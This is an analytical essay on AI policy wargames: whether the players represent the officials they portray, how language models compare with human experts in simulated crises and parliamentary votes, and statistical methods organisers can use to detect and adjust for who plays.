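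The companies' motives are also uncertain. A company may delay a release because it fears a catastrophe, or because it wants to avoid lawsuits, regulation or an embarrassing failure. In August, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had to reassure investors about both safety and growth. Players who portray executives face none of these pressures, and might release a flawed model that a real company would hold back for commercial reasons alone.

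The 43 games of Intelligence Rising may also be out of date, because they ended in July 2024, when no company had a model like GPT-6 Astra. Their players may have portrayed the executives of 2024 quite accurately, but the executives may have changed since. In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Executives who want everyone to slow down but expect their rivals to keep going are in much the same position as the company teams in the game, who argued for safety and then raced. The decisions of 2026 show that such executives will accept short delays, but no company has yet had to choose between a long delay and losing the race.

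## Can language models stand in for officials who cannot be recruited?

Language models can produce plausible moves for an official, but there is little evidence that the official would make the same ones. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes text in response to a prompt. To use one as a player, an organiser describes to it the scenario and the official's career, age and opinions, then asks what that person would do.

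Hafner-Burton's team spent two years finding a hundred elites, which makes language models an attractive alternative. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players need months for dozens. At that speed, an organiser could run the control games that most wargames lack.

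### The Stanford comparison

The most detailed comparison of models and experts comes from Stanford University. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models responded to the same simulated crisis. The experts came from universities, the armed forces, intelligence and government, so not all of them were elites.

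Players act as deputy cabinet officials advising the American president. Chinese militia boats are harassing an American carrier group near Taiwan. In the first move, each team decides when the ships may fire and whether to use a new AI-controlled defence system. By the second move, the system has killed people on the Chinese boats, and the team plans a response. Teams have 21 possible actions across the two moves.

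For each simulated game, Lamparth and colleagues gave a model the backgrounds of six players. The model wrote their discussion and then stated the team's decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the instructions.

| Model | Actions chosen about as often as by experts | Favoured more than by experts in the second move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | Defence production, calling up reservists or a draft |
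| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | Defence production, domestic intelligence |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | Defence production, special operations |

The two more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did. A match means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the margin of error on that difference is about 18 percentage points for an action that half the teams choose, so the experts and the models may still differ considerably on some of the matched actions.

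In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the new weapon pick targets while a human decided whether to shoot.

The models matched the experts better on how decisions changed with the scenario than on how often each decision was made. Lamparth and colleagues varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and how aggressive China was. Only China's behaviour significantly changed the decisions of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. This resembles Kertzer's result for officials and the public, but it's weaker evidence, because a comparison between two halves of 48 teams can reliably detect only effects of about 40 percentage points or larger.

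### Pacifists and sociopaths

A model can stand in for a particular official only if describing that official to it changes its decisions. In the Stanford game, Lamparth and colleagues varied the simulated players' ages, genders and professions and found no significant difference in any action for any model.

That could be realistic up to a point, since expertise made little visible difference in some human wargames either. So the researchers went further and described everyone on a team as either a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". Again they found no significant difference. With 80 games of each kind, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 22 points. Six real pacifists would surely differ from six sociopaths by more than that in an armed standoff.

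The simulated discussions also differed from real ones because players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when prompted to argue. Without disagreement, a simulated team cannot outvote its most aggressive member, as human teams sometimes do.

Part of the problem may be that one model wrote the lines of all six players. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a separately trained model for each player might respond more to the player's background but would take much more computing power.

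### Are the models more aggressive than people?

Lamparth and colleagues warned that simulated teams can be more aggressive than experts. An exercise at George Mason University had the opposite result. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game from December 2023 in which nine people, many of them former officials, played a committee of the National Security Council. GPT-4 played the same committee separately, knowing only the members' job titles.

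The human team threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed sweeping sanctions and sent the navy to escort merchant ships through a Chinese blockade. Its members remembered the "Tanker War" of the 1980s and took the idea of escorts from it. GPT-4 mostly recommended diplomacy and defensive measures. The American staff playing China backed down against the human team but seized Kinmen and Matsu, two Taiwanese-held island groups, in the game against GPT-4.

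The pattern reversed in one case, when Chinese forces gathered near those islands. GPT-4 recommended preparing a rapid military response, while the humans judged the islands indefensible and refused to authorise force to protect them.

This was a single game, so another run with the same players might have gone differently. The staff playing China also weren't fully separated from the human team's discussions, and Jaffer and Jones suspect these staff may have reasoned as Americans.

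The gap changed direction even though both studies used versions of GPT-4 and closely related scenarios. Differences in model and prompt may explain this, since both can greatly affect the results. In the Stanford game, GPT-3.5 ordered ships to fire on Chinese vessels 23 points more often than GPT-4 did. When Lamparth and colleagues included the president's priorities in the prompt, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 opened fire 17 points more often than without them. All three models also became more aggressive when they wrote out a discussion before deciding. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts.

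The measure of aggression may also explain some of the difference. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. In the second move, they classed only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory, and counted gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive. A model that selects nearly every option therefore gets a high score. GPT-4 produced similarly long lists at George Mason, but Jaffer and Jones judged it by reading its proposals and found it cautious.

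### Nuclear games with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. They never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

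The scenario again made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

The rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won. No human officials played the game, so there is no way to tell how much of the 95% is due to the models and how much to the rules. People playing SIGNAL, which also awards points for territory, used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games.

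Payne made one leader a cautious, intellectual president and the other an unpredictable premier with a taste for risk. The models mentioned these traits when explaining their moves, and Gemini, playing the premier, cited his reputation for refusing to be intimidated. But each model kept its distinctive pattern of play whichever leader it portrayed.

Payne offers this as evidence that the Cold War setting did not determine the results. It is discouraging for an organiser who wants to simulate a particular official, because the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the choice of leader.

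League and Dawson ran a smaller test with two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The AI players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the analysts gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. The victory conditions in Intelligence Rising may have similarly pushed human players towards racing.

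League and Dawson played each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from Payne's menu, so the analysts can't say which difference between the two games mattered. Language could also be a factor. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were all in English and cites research in which models expressed different values when prompted in Arabic.

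### Checking simulated politicians against real ones

The best test of a simulated official is to compare its decisions with those of the real one. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) did this for 710 members and 47 important votes in 2024. They gave several models each politician's name, age, country, party and similar details, along with anonymised speeches from the debate. The best results came from a version of Meta's Llama 3 whose training data ended before the first vote, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

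The researchers scored each type of vote (for, against or abstain) with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's predictions of that vote that were correct, and R is the share of the actual votes of that type that it predicted. They then averaged the three scores, weighting each by how common the vote was. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a program that always predicted "for" would have P = 0.77 and R = 1 for that vote, which gives an F1 of 0.87. It would score zero for the other two, and its weighted average would be about 0.67.

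The best model scored 0.79, a little over a third of the way from 0.67 to a perfect 1. It also correctly predicted the majority position of each political group 86% of the time.

So describing a politician can change a model's decisions, unlike in the Stanford game. One likely reason is that national party was the most useful detail in the description, and the link between party and vote is well documented in models' training text. No comparable record exists of how deputy defence secretaries behave in a missile crisis.

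The model predicted the votes of centre-left and progressive politicians best and those of politicians at the extremes worst, and it hardly ever predicted an abstention. When it was given no politician to portray, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. Kreutner and colleagues conclude that models struggle to portray people whose views differ from the models' own leanings. If the same is true in wargames, a model will be least reliable when portraying hardliners and hostile leaders, who are also among the hardest people to recruit.

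A crisis without precedent may be even harder to simulate. When League and Dawson had models play Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. The models seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the game.

More detailed information about a person might help. Kreutner and colleagues cite a study in which models based on long interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves repeated them two weeks later. But an official willing to give a long interview could probably be recruited for a game anyway, although one interview could be used for many games.

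### An AI in the role of Russia

Organisers have neither an interview nor a set of comparable decisions for most foreign leaders, so they ask experts whether the portrayal looks right. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries. The game's crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

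The attachés and a separate group of Russia specialists recognised many of the AI's tactics, such as invented legal claims, staged video and deniable undersea operations. But they found the AI too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or used the personal pressure between heads of state that they associate with Vladimir Putin.

Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and contained no profile of Putin's personality. She suggests adding a profile that includes triggers for disproportionate action. This could make the portrayal more accurate, or it could only bring it closer to the experts' image of Putin. Experts can share a mistaken stereotype, as American foreign policy elites did about their own public, and a model built to satisfy them would repeat that stereotype in every game.

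### Data about models or about people?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to replacing human players with language models. They argue that games between models yield data about models, and that treating these games as wargames is a "category error". A wargame is a way of studying human judgement, including which intelligence players distrust and how a team restrains or encourages its members.

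Panda and Reddie also doubt that the available text represents officials' thinking. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

League and Dawson agree that games played only by AI reveal more about the models than about how humans would fight, but reply that human players are also biased, in ways no experiment can fully control. An organiser can hold a model's background and information fixed, change one detail at a time, and compare the results with human play. Payne likewise argues that simulation could be a powerful tool once researchers know where models do and don't reason like people.

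This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't yet justify using the models as substitutes. League and Dawson themselves compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight however often one uses it. If a model's rate of ordering strikes differs from the officials' rate by b, the typical error after n games is

√(b² + p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the model's own rate. Suppose officials would strike in 20% of games and the model strikes in 40%. After 1,000 games the typical error is still 20 points. Thirty-three games with real officials, which have no such bias, would have a typical error of about 7.

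Biases this large are plausible. In the Stanford game, GPT-3.5 called up reservists or a draft 52 points more often than GPT-4 did, so at least one of them must have differed from the experts by 26 points or more. Training a model on human play doesn't necessarily remove the problem. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, trained a model on data from a tabletop exercise and generated hundreds of possible courses for a conflict over Taiwan. The results still depend on the judgement of the people who played the exercise.

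League and Dawson also reply that officials will increasingly take advice from AI, so its behaviour in a crisis is worth studying for its own sake. In a game about such a crisis, a language model could be the most representative player for the role of AI adviser.

Models can also be useful even if they don't behave like the officials they stand in for. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests using AI to explore where escalation might run out of control. A simulated game can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, even if it can't show how likely officials are to take it. At George Mason University, GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda that the human team had not considered. The players said afterwards that they would probably have adopted many of these ideas if an adviser had raised them.

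## How can organisers detect and reduce the effects of who plays?

Organisers can rarely recruit the people their games portray, and language models are not yet a dependable substitute. But organisers still decide whom to invite, who gets which role, what to ask the players and what to publish about them. Most of the useful measures are cheap, with the exception of running the same game with a second pool of players.

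### Deciding whom the game needs

Before inviting anyone, an organiser should write down which population each role stands for. "The president" might mean the person now in office or American presidents in general. A former Democratic official could suit the general role but be a poor choice to portray a sitting Republican president. Deciding in advance stops the organiser from claiming later that the game was about whichever group turned up.

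Whether a game needs office-holders depends on its purpose. In *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021) define elites as top decision-makers, from legislators and ambassadors to presidents. They argue that experiments on elites are most useful for studying how elites behave, and add little to the study of how people in general behave. By that standard, a game that teaches students about AI policy needs no officials, but a game meant to show what presidents do needs players as close to presidents as possible. When heads of government cannot be recruited, Dietrich and colleagues suggest using their advisers, cabinet members, diplomats and senior officers.

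Some questions can be studied with players who share only one feature of high office. Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, in *Experiments and Surveys on Political Elites* (2022), recommend designs for studying what sets elites apart without access to elites themselves. A game organiser could apply this by identifying which feature matters for the decision. If it is accountability, students who must defend their choice to a panel of journalists may be more useful than retired ministers who don't have to defend theirs to anyone.

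A working group of 17 experienced wargamers says in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) that players should share the tastes and beliefs of the people they portray, and ideally be those people. But it also says that a game's sponsor should play the opponent, never the sponsor's own side. These recommendations conflict when an AI company commissions a game about itself. Its executives are the best available players for their own roles, but they have an interest in making the company look responsible. They could play themselves in a game that somebody else pays for, and play a rival in a game that their company pays for. The conflict matters in practice because clients paid for 22 of the 43 Intelligence Rising sessions, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

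### Getting them to take part

Face-to-face requests work best for recruiting politicians. Vis and Stolwijk compared response rates in 342 surveys of political elites, including candidates, local politicians and members of parliament. Postal and online surveys had response rates 21 to 23 percentage points lower than face-to-face ones, after adjustment for country, type of politician and survey project. Response rates were 18 points higher among candidates for national office than among members of the European Parliament, and 16 points higher among local politicians. The politicians who are easiest to recruit may therefore be among the least powerful.

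Officials are sometimes easier to recruit than Hafner-Burton found. Dietrich and colleagues had response rates of 53% and 85% in two surveys of elites that they ran. Many officials may not accept payment, but nearly all respondents in these two surveys wanted to hear the results, so an organiser can offer a briefing instead of a fee. The researchers also advise keeping a survey to five or ten minutes. A game takes half a day or more, so many fewer people will agree to play. An organiser might get more senior players by inviting them only for the hour in which the president makes the main decision.

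Persistence helps too. One of the three researchers sends up to three emails, three days apart, and then telephones. Some of the specialists whom Vis and Stolwijk consulted keep asking until they get a definite no. Many of them also recommend going through "someone who knows someone", but Intelligence Rising ended up with such similar players because it recruited by word of mouth. An organiser can avoid this by first listing the people who fit the role, such as everyone who held a certain post under the last four presidents, and then looking for contacts who can reach them.

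Organisers can also use the list to check who accepted. A low response rate does little harm if the people who come resemble those who don't. Vis and Stolwijk cite an experiment on American state legislators in which about 30% answered by post and 10% online, yet both samples were representative. The sender of the invitation can also affect whether people accept. *Accessibility and Equity in the Research Process* reports that elites were more likely to schedule an interview when a woman contacted them.

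Players who hold sensitive jobs need to know what the organiser will publish. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021) reports that officials were more willing to take part when they were sure of anonymity, knew an ethics board had approved the study and understood how it would benefit them. A game can't offer full anonymity because the other players are in the room, so everyone has to agree to keep names and remarks private. Otherwise, an engineer who portrays her own chief executive releasing a dangerous model could damage her career.

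Recruiting sceptics of AI risk takes deliberate effort, because a game about an AI catastrophe attracts people who fear one. The organiser can ask for views on AI risk on the registration form and reserve places for people who think it is exaggerated. If only a few sceptics come, it may be better to put them on the same teams. Twelve sceptics spread over twelve games would each be outvoted in a team of three, but together they could fill four company teams and show how a sceptical company behaves.

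### Assigning roles and briefing players

Letting players choose their roles adds another kind of selection, since the most dominant person may take the presidency and the most worried may ask to run the safety team. Assigning roles by lot breaks this link between personality and role. If four players in ten are safety-minded and the president is chosen by lot, about 8 games in 20 will have a safety-minded president, and the organiser can compare those games with the other 12.

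Organisers should preferably decide who is qualified for each set of roles and draw lots within that group. Drawing lots among all the players would waste expertise, because a former trade negotiator might end up running a Chinese AI company. In a game with elections, the organiser can also keep a player from the other party in reserve, since American players of Intelligence Rising found it hard to switch parties.

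Even if organisers cast the best-qualified player as president, an unrepresentative cabinet could lead that player to make unrepresentative decisions. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They found that aggressive decisions became more likely as hawks dominated the debate, even after accounting for the president's own views.

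Mixing people of different backgrounds in a team is only a partial remedy. In three large experiments, Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues (2022) found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict, such as taking gambles to avoid a loss. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. But most people share these biases and disagree about AI, so a mixed team may do more to correct mistaken beliefs about AI than to reduce these biases.

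A role brief should rest on the portrayed person's record. Kertzer and Mitsuru Mukaigawara have proposed guidelines for inferring how leaders think from their speeches and writings, and tested them on 30,593 texts by 14 American presidents. They advise researchers to use enough text, choose suitable people for comparison, and say how uncertain the result is. Instead of "the president is a hawk", a brief based on this advice would say something like "the president threatened force more often than the last three presidents, but seldom used it". Players can act on that description without copying the brief writer's opinion of the president.

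### Asking each player two questions

The organiser can find out whether players are following their own preferences or portraying someone else by asking each of them, privately and just before the team discusses a decision:

- What would you do?
- What would the person you are portraying do?

Suppose that 40 players of chief executives must decide whether to pause the release of a dangerous AI system, and give these invented answers:

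| | Expect the executive to pause | Expect the executive to release |
|---|---|---|
| Would pause themselves | 7 players | 21 players |
| Would release themselves | 1 player | 11 players |

So 28 of the 40 (70%) would pause themselves, but only 8 (20%) expect the executive to. If the players then pause in 12 cases (30%), their play is much closer to their forecasts than to their preferences. In the earlier model, in which the chance of a pause is a weighted average of the two, players give their own preference a weight of

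w = (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.2.

With only 40 decisions, the true weight could be anywhere from zero to nearly a half. The most informative players are the 21 who would pause the system themselves but expect the executive to release it. They were trying to portray the executive if most of them released it, and acting as themselves if most paused it.

If players' moves match their own preferences, the organiser needs different players or firmer instructions. If the moves match their forecasts of what executives would do, the organiser should compare those forecasts with what companies have done. New players will then help only if they expect executives to behave differently.

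The method assumes that players can keep the two answers separate, which is doubtful. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), the researcher Alexander Furnas says that unelected elites, such as officials, lobbyists and journalists, think public opinion is closer to their own than it is. He says that those who strongly supported a policy and those who strongly opposed it differed by 20 to 25 points in their estimates of public support for it. The foreign policy elites studied by Kertzer, Busby and colleagues relied mostly on stereotypes instead, so how much people project their own views seems to vary with the subject.

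An organiser can check the table for signs that players are projecting their own choices onto the executive. Of the players who would themselves pause, 25% expect the executive to pause, compared with 8% of the others. With 40 players, that gap could easily be due to chance. Even a reliable gap could also have another explanation, since someone who thinks the system is very dangerous may expect any sensible person to pause.

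Imagining oneself as a leader can also strengthen a person's own views. In *Putting Things in Perspective*, Kertzer and Renshon report three experiments in which taking another person's perspective made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish. If AI games work the same way, safety-minded players would be more cautious as president than as themselves. The players of Intelligence Rising, who had victory conditions to meet, don't seem to have behaved like that, but nobody asked them both what they would do in their roles and what they would do as themselves.

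The questions may influence play, because a player who notices that her answers differ may try harder to stay in role. Asking the questions in only a random half of the games would show whether this happens. The organiser should also vary which question comes first, since people may adjust their second answer to fit the first.

Players who work for the organisation they portray may not answer frankly, even in private. A list experiment avoids revealing any individual's answer. Half the respondents see a list of, say, three harmless statements and report only how many are true. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "My company would release a model that had failed a safety test." The difference between the two averages estimates the share who believe the sensitive statement. Dietrich and colleagues describe how Swedlund used this method with aid officials in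 Africa. She estimated that over 45% thought their agency would keep paying a government that violently repressed its opponents, as long as it cooperated in other ways.

List experiments are imprecise, however. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, even 200 people in each half give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The method is therefore better for a survey of company staff, whose results could inform the role briefs, than for a single game.

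### Running one scenario with two pools

The most direct way to test whether the players matter is to give the same game to two pools of players. Scholten and Zhirkov (2025) made a similar comparison in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, giving identical survey experiments to US State Department employees and ordinary citizens. A comparison of games also needs the same rules, starting point and facilitators for both pools. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators judged the results of players' improvised actions and differed somewhat in how they decided whether an advanced AI was safe. If one facilitator ran all the games for officials and another ran all the games for students, organisers couldn't tell whether the players or the facilitators had caused a difference in results.

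The main obstacle is the number of games. Suppose that one pool pauses in 30% of games and the other in 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each pool must play about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

games, where p₁ and p₂ are the two pause rates. Here that is

7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.09 ≈ 39,

or about 40 games per pool. The whole Intelligence Rising study covered 43 games, so the comparison would take nearly twice as many. At the pace of that study it would last about seven years, and with ten players per game it would need 400 people from each pool. Smaller gaps are harder still to detect. Telling 30% from 50% takes about 90 games per pool, and telling 30% from 40% about 350.

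A handful of games can still reveal an extreme difference. If two pools play five games each, and one pauses in all five while the other pauses in none, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If one pauses in four games and the other in one, the evidence is weak, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

Private answers make better use of a small number of games. If all ten players say what they would do in the president's place, four games yield 40 answers. Players in the same game tend to resemble one another, though, because they often come from the same organisation and have just seen the same events. To allow for this, the organiser multiplies the required number of answers by

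1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of players per game and ρ measures how alike their answers are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' to 1 for identical. With ten players and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each pool needs about 76 answers, or eight games. That is a fifth of the original number. But the answers show what individuals would choose, and a team may choose differently after arguing about it.

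Another way to save time is to play only the turn in which the main decision occurs. Such a game might take an hour, and several groups could play at once, but players would have less context. Ryan Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) found that adding detail to survey experiments reduced the effects of their treatments, so a stripped-down game may exaggerate how strongly players react to a warning or a threat.

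### Adjusting the results afterwards

If a pool has too many safety-minded players, the organiser can give their games less weight. Each game's weight is

w = share of the group in the target population / share of the group in the games.

Imagine 40 games. In 30 of them the chief executive is played by someone safety-minded and pauses 60% of the time, while in the other 10 a sceptic plays the role and pauses 20% of the time. The overall rate is 50%. If only 30% of real chief executives are safety-minded, the weights are 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 and 0.7/0.25 = 2.8, and the adjusted rate is

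0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%.

The adjustment makes the estimate less precise because ten of the 40 games now get most of the weight, so the 40 games provide about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones. The adjustment also assumes that safety-minded players decide like safety-minded executives, and sceptical players like sceptical executives. This is most plausible when the gap between players and office-holders comes from their backgrounds, as Kertzer concluded about many gaps in foreign policy opinions.

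The organiser also has to know the make-up of the target population. For a parliament this is easy, since members' party, sex and experience are public. Nobody has measured what share of AI company chief executives are safety-minded, so the organiser should try several values. In the example, the adjusted rate is 24% if 10% of them are safety-minded and 40% if 50% are.

Reweighting fails when a group is missing. If no sceptic had played a chief executive, the sceptics' weight would be 0.7 divided by zero. The games would show only that the safety-minded 30% of executives pause 60% of the time. The other 70% might never pause or always pause, so the overall rate could be anything from 18% to 88%. Most games have the same problem with people who have held high office, because they include none.

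### What to publish about the players

Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers examine a wargame from its aims to its analysis. They cite three conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: researchers who think they already know the answer, career pressure, and experiments that others don't expect to reproduce exactly. They say wargaming meets all three, though this does not mean that organisers are dishonest. An organiser who is sure that companies will race meets the first condition, and may see no reason to ask whether the players caused the result.

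Readers can judge for themselves if the report describes the players. For a set of ten games, the description could be as short as this invented one:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Whom the main role stands for | American presidents in general |
| Recruitment | Staff emailed 250 contacts in AI policy, and 100 played |
| Experience | 6 had worked in government and 11 at AI companies |
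| Views before the game | 58 thought an AI catastrophe at least 10% likely |
| Who played the president | 7 AI safety researchers and 3 students, chosen by lot |
| Instructions and goals | Decide as a president would; teams score points for leading in AI |
| Private answers of the ten presidents | 6 would pause themselves; 1 expected a president to |
| Games recorded | All 10 |

Totals like these show a lot about the pool without naming anyone. If a category contains just one recognisable person, such as the only former deputy secretary, the organiser can merge it with another category.

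The description should also affect how the report words its findings. A careless report on these games might say:

> American presidents refused to pause AI development 80% of the time.

No president took part, and the percentage comes from only ten games. Even among similar players, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A better version would be:

In eight of ten games, the player portraying the American president refused to pause AI development. Seven of these ten players were AI safety researchers, and none had held public office. Six said privately that they would have paused, but nine expected a president to refuse.
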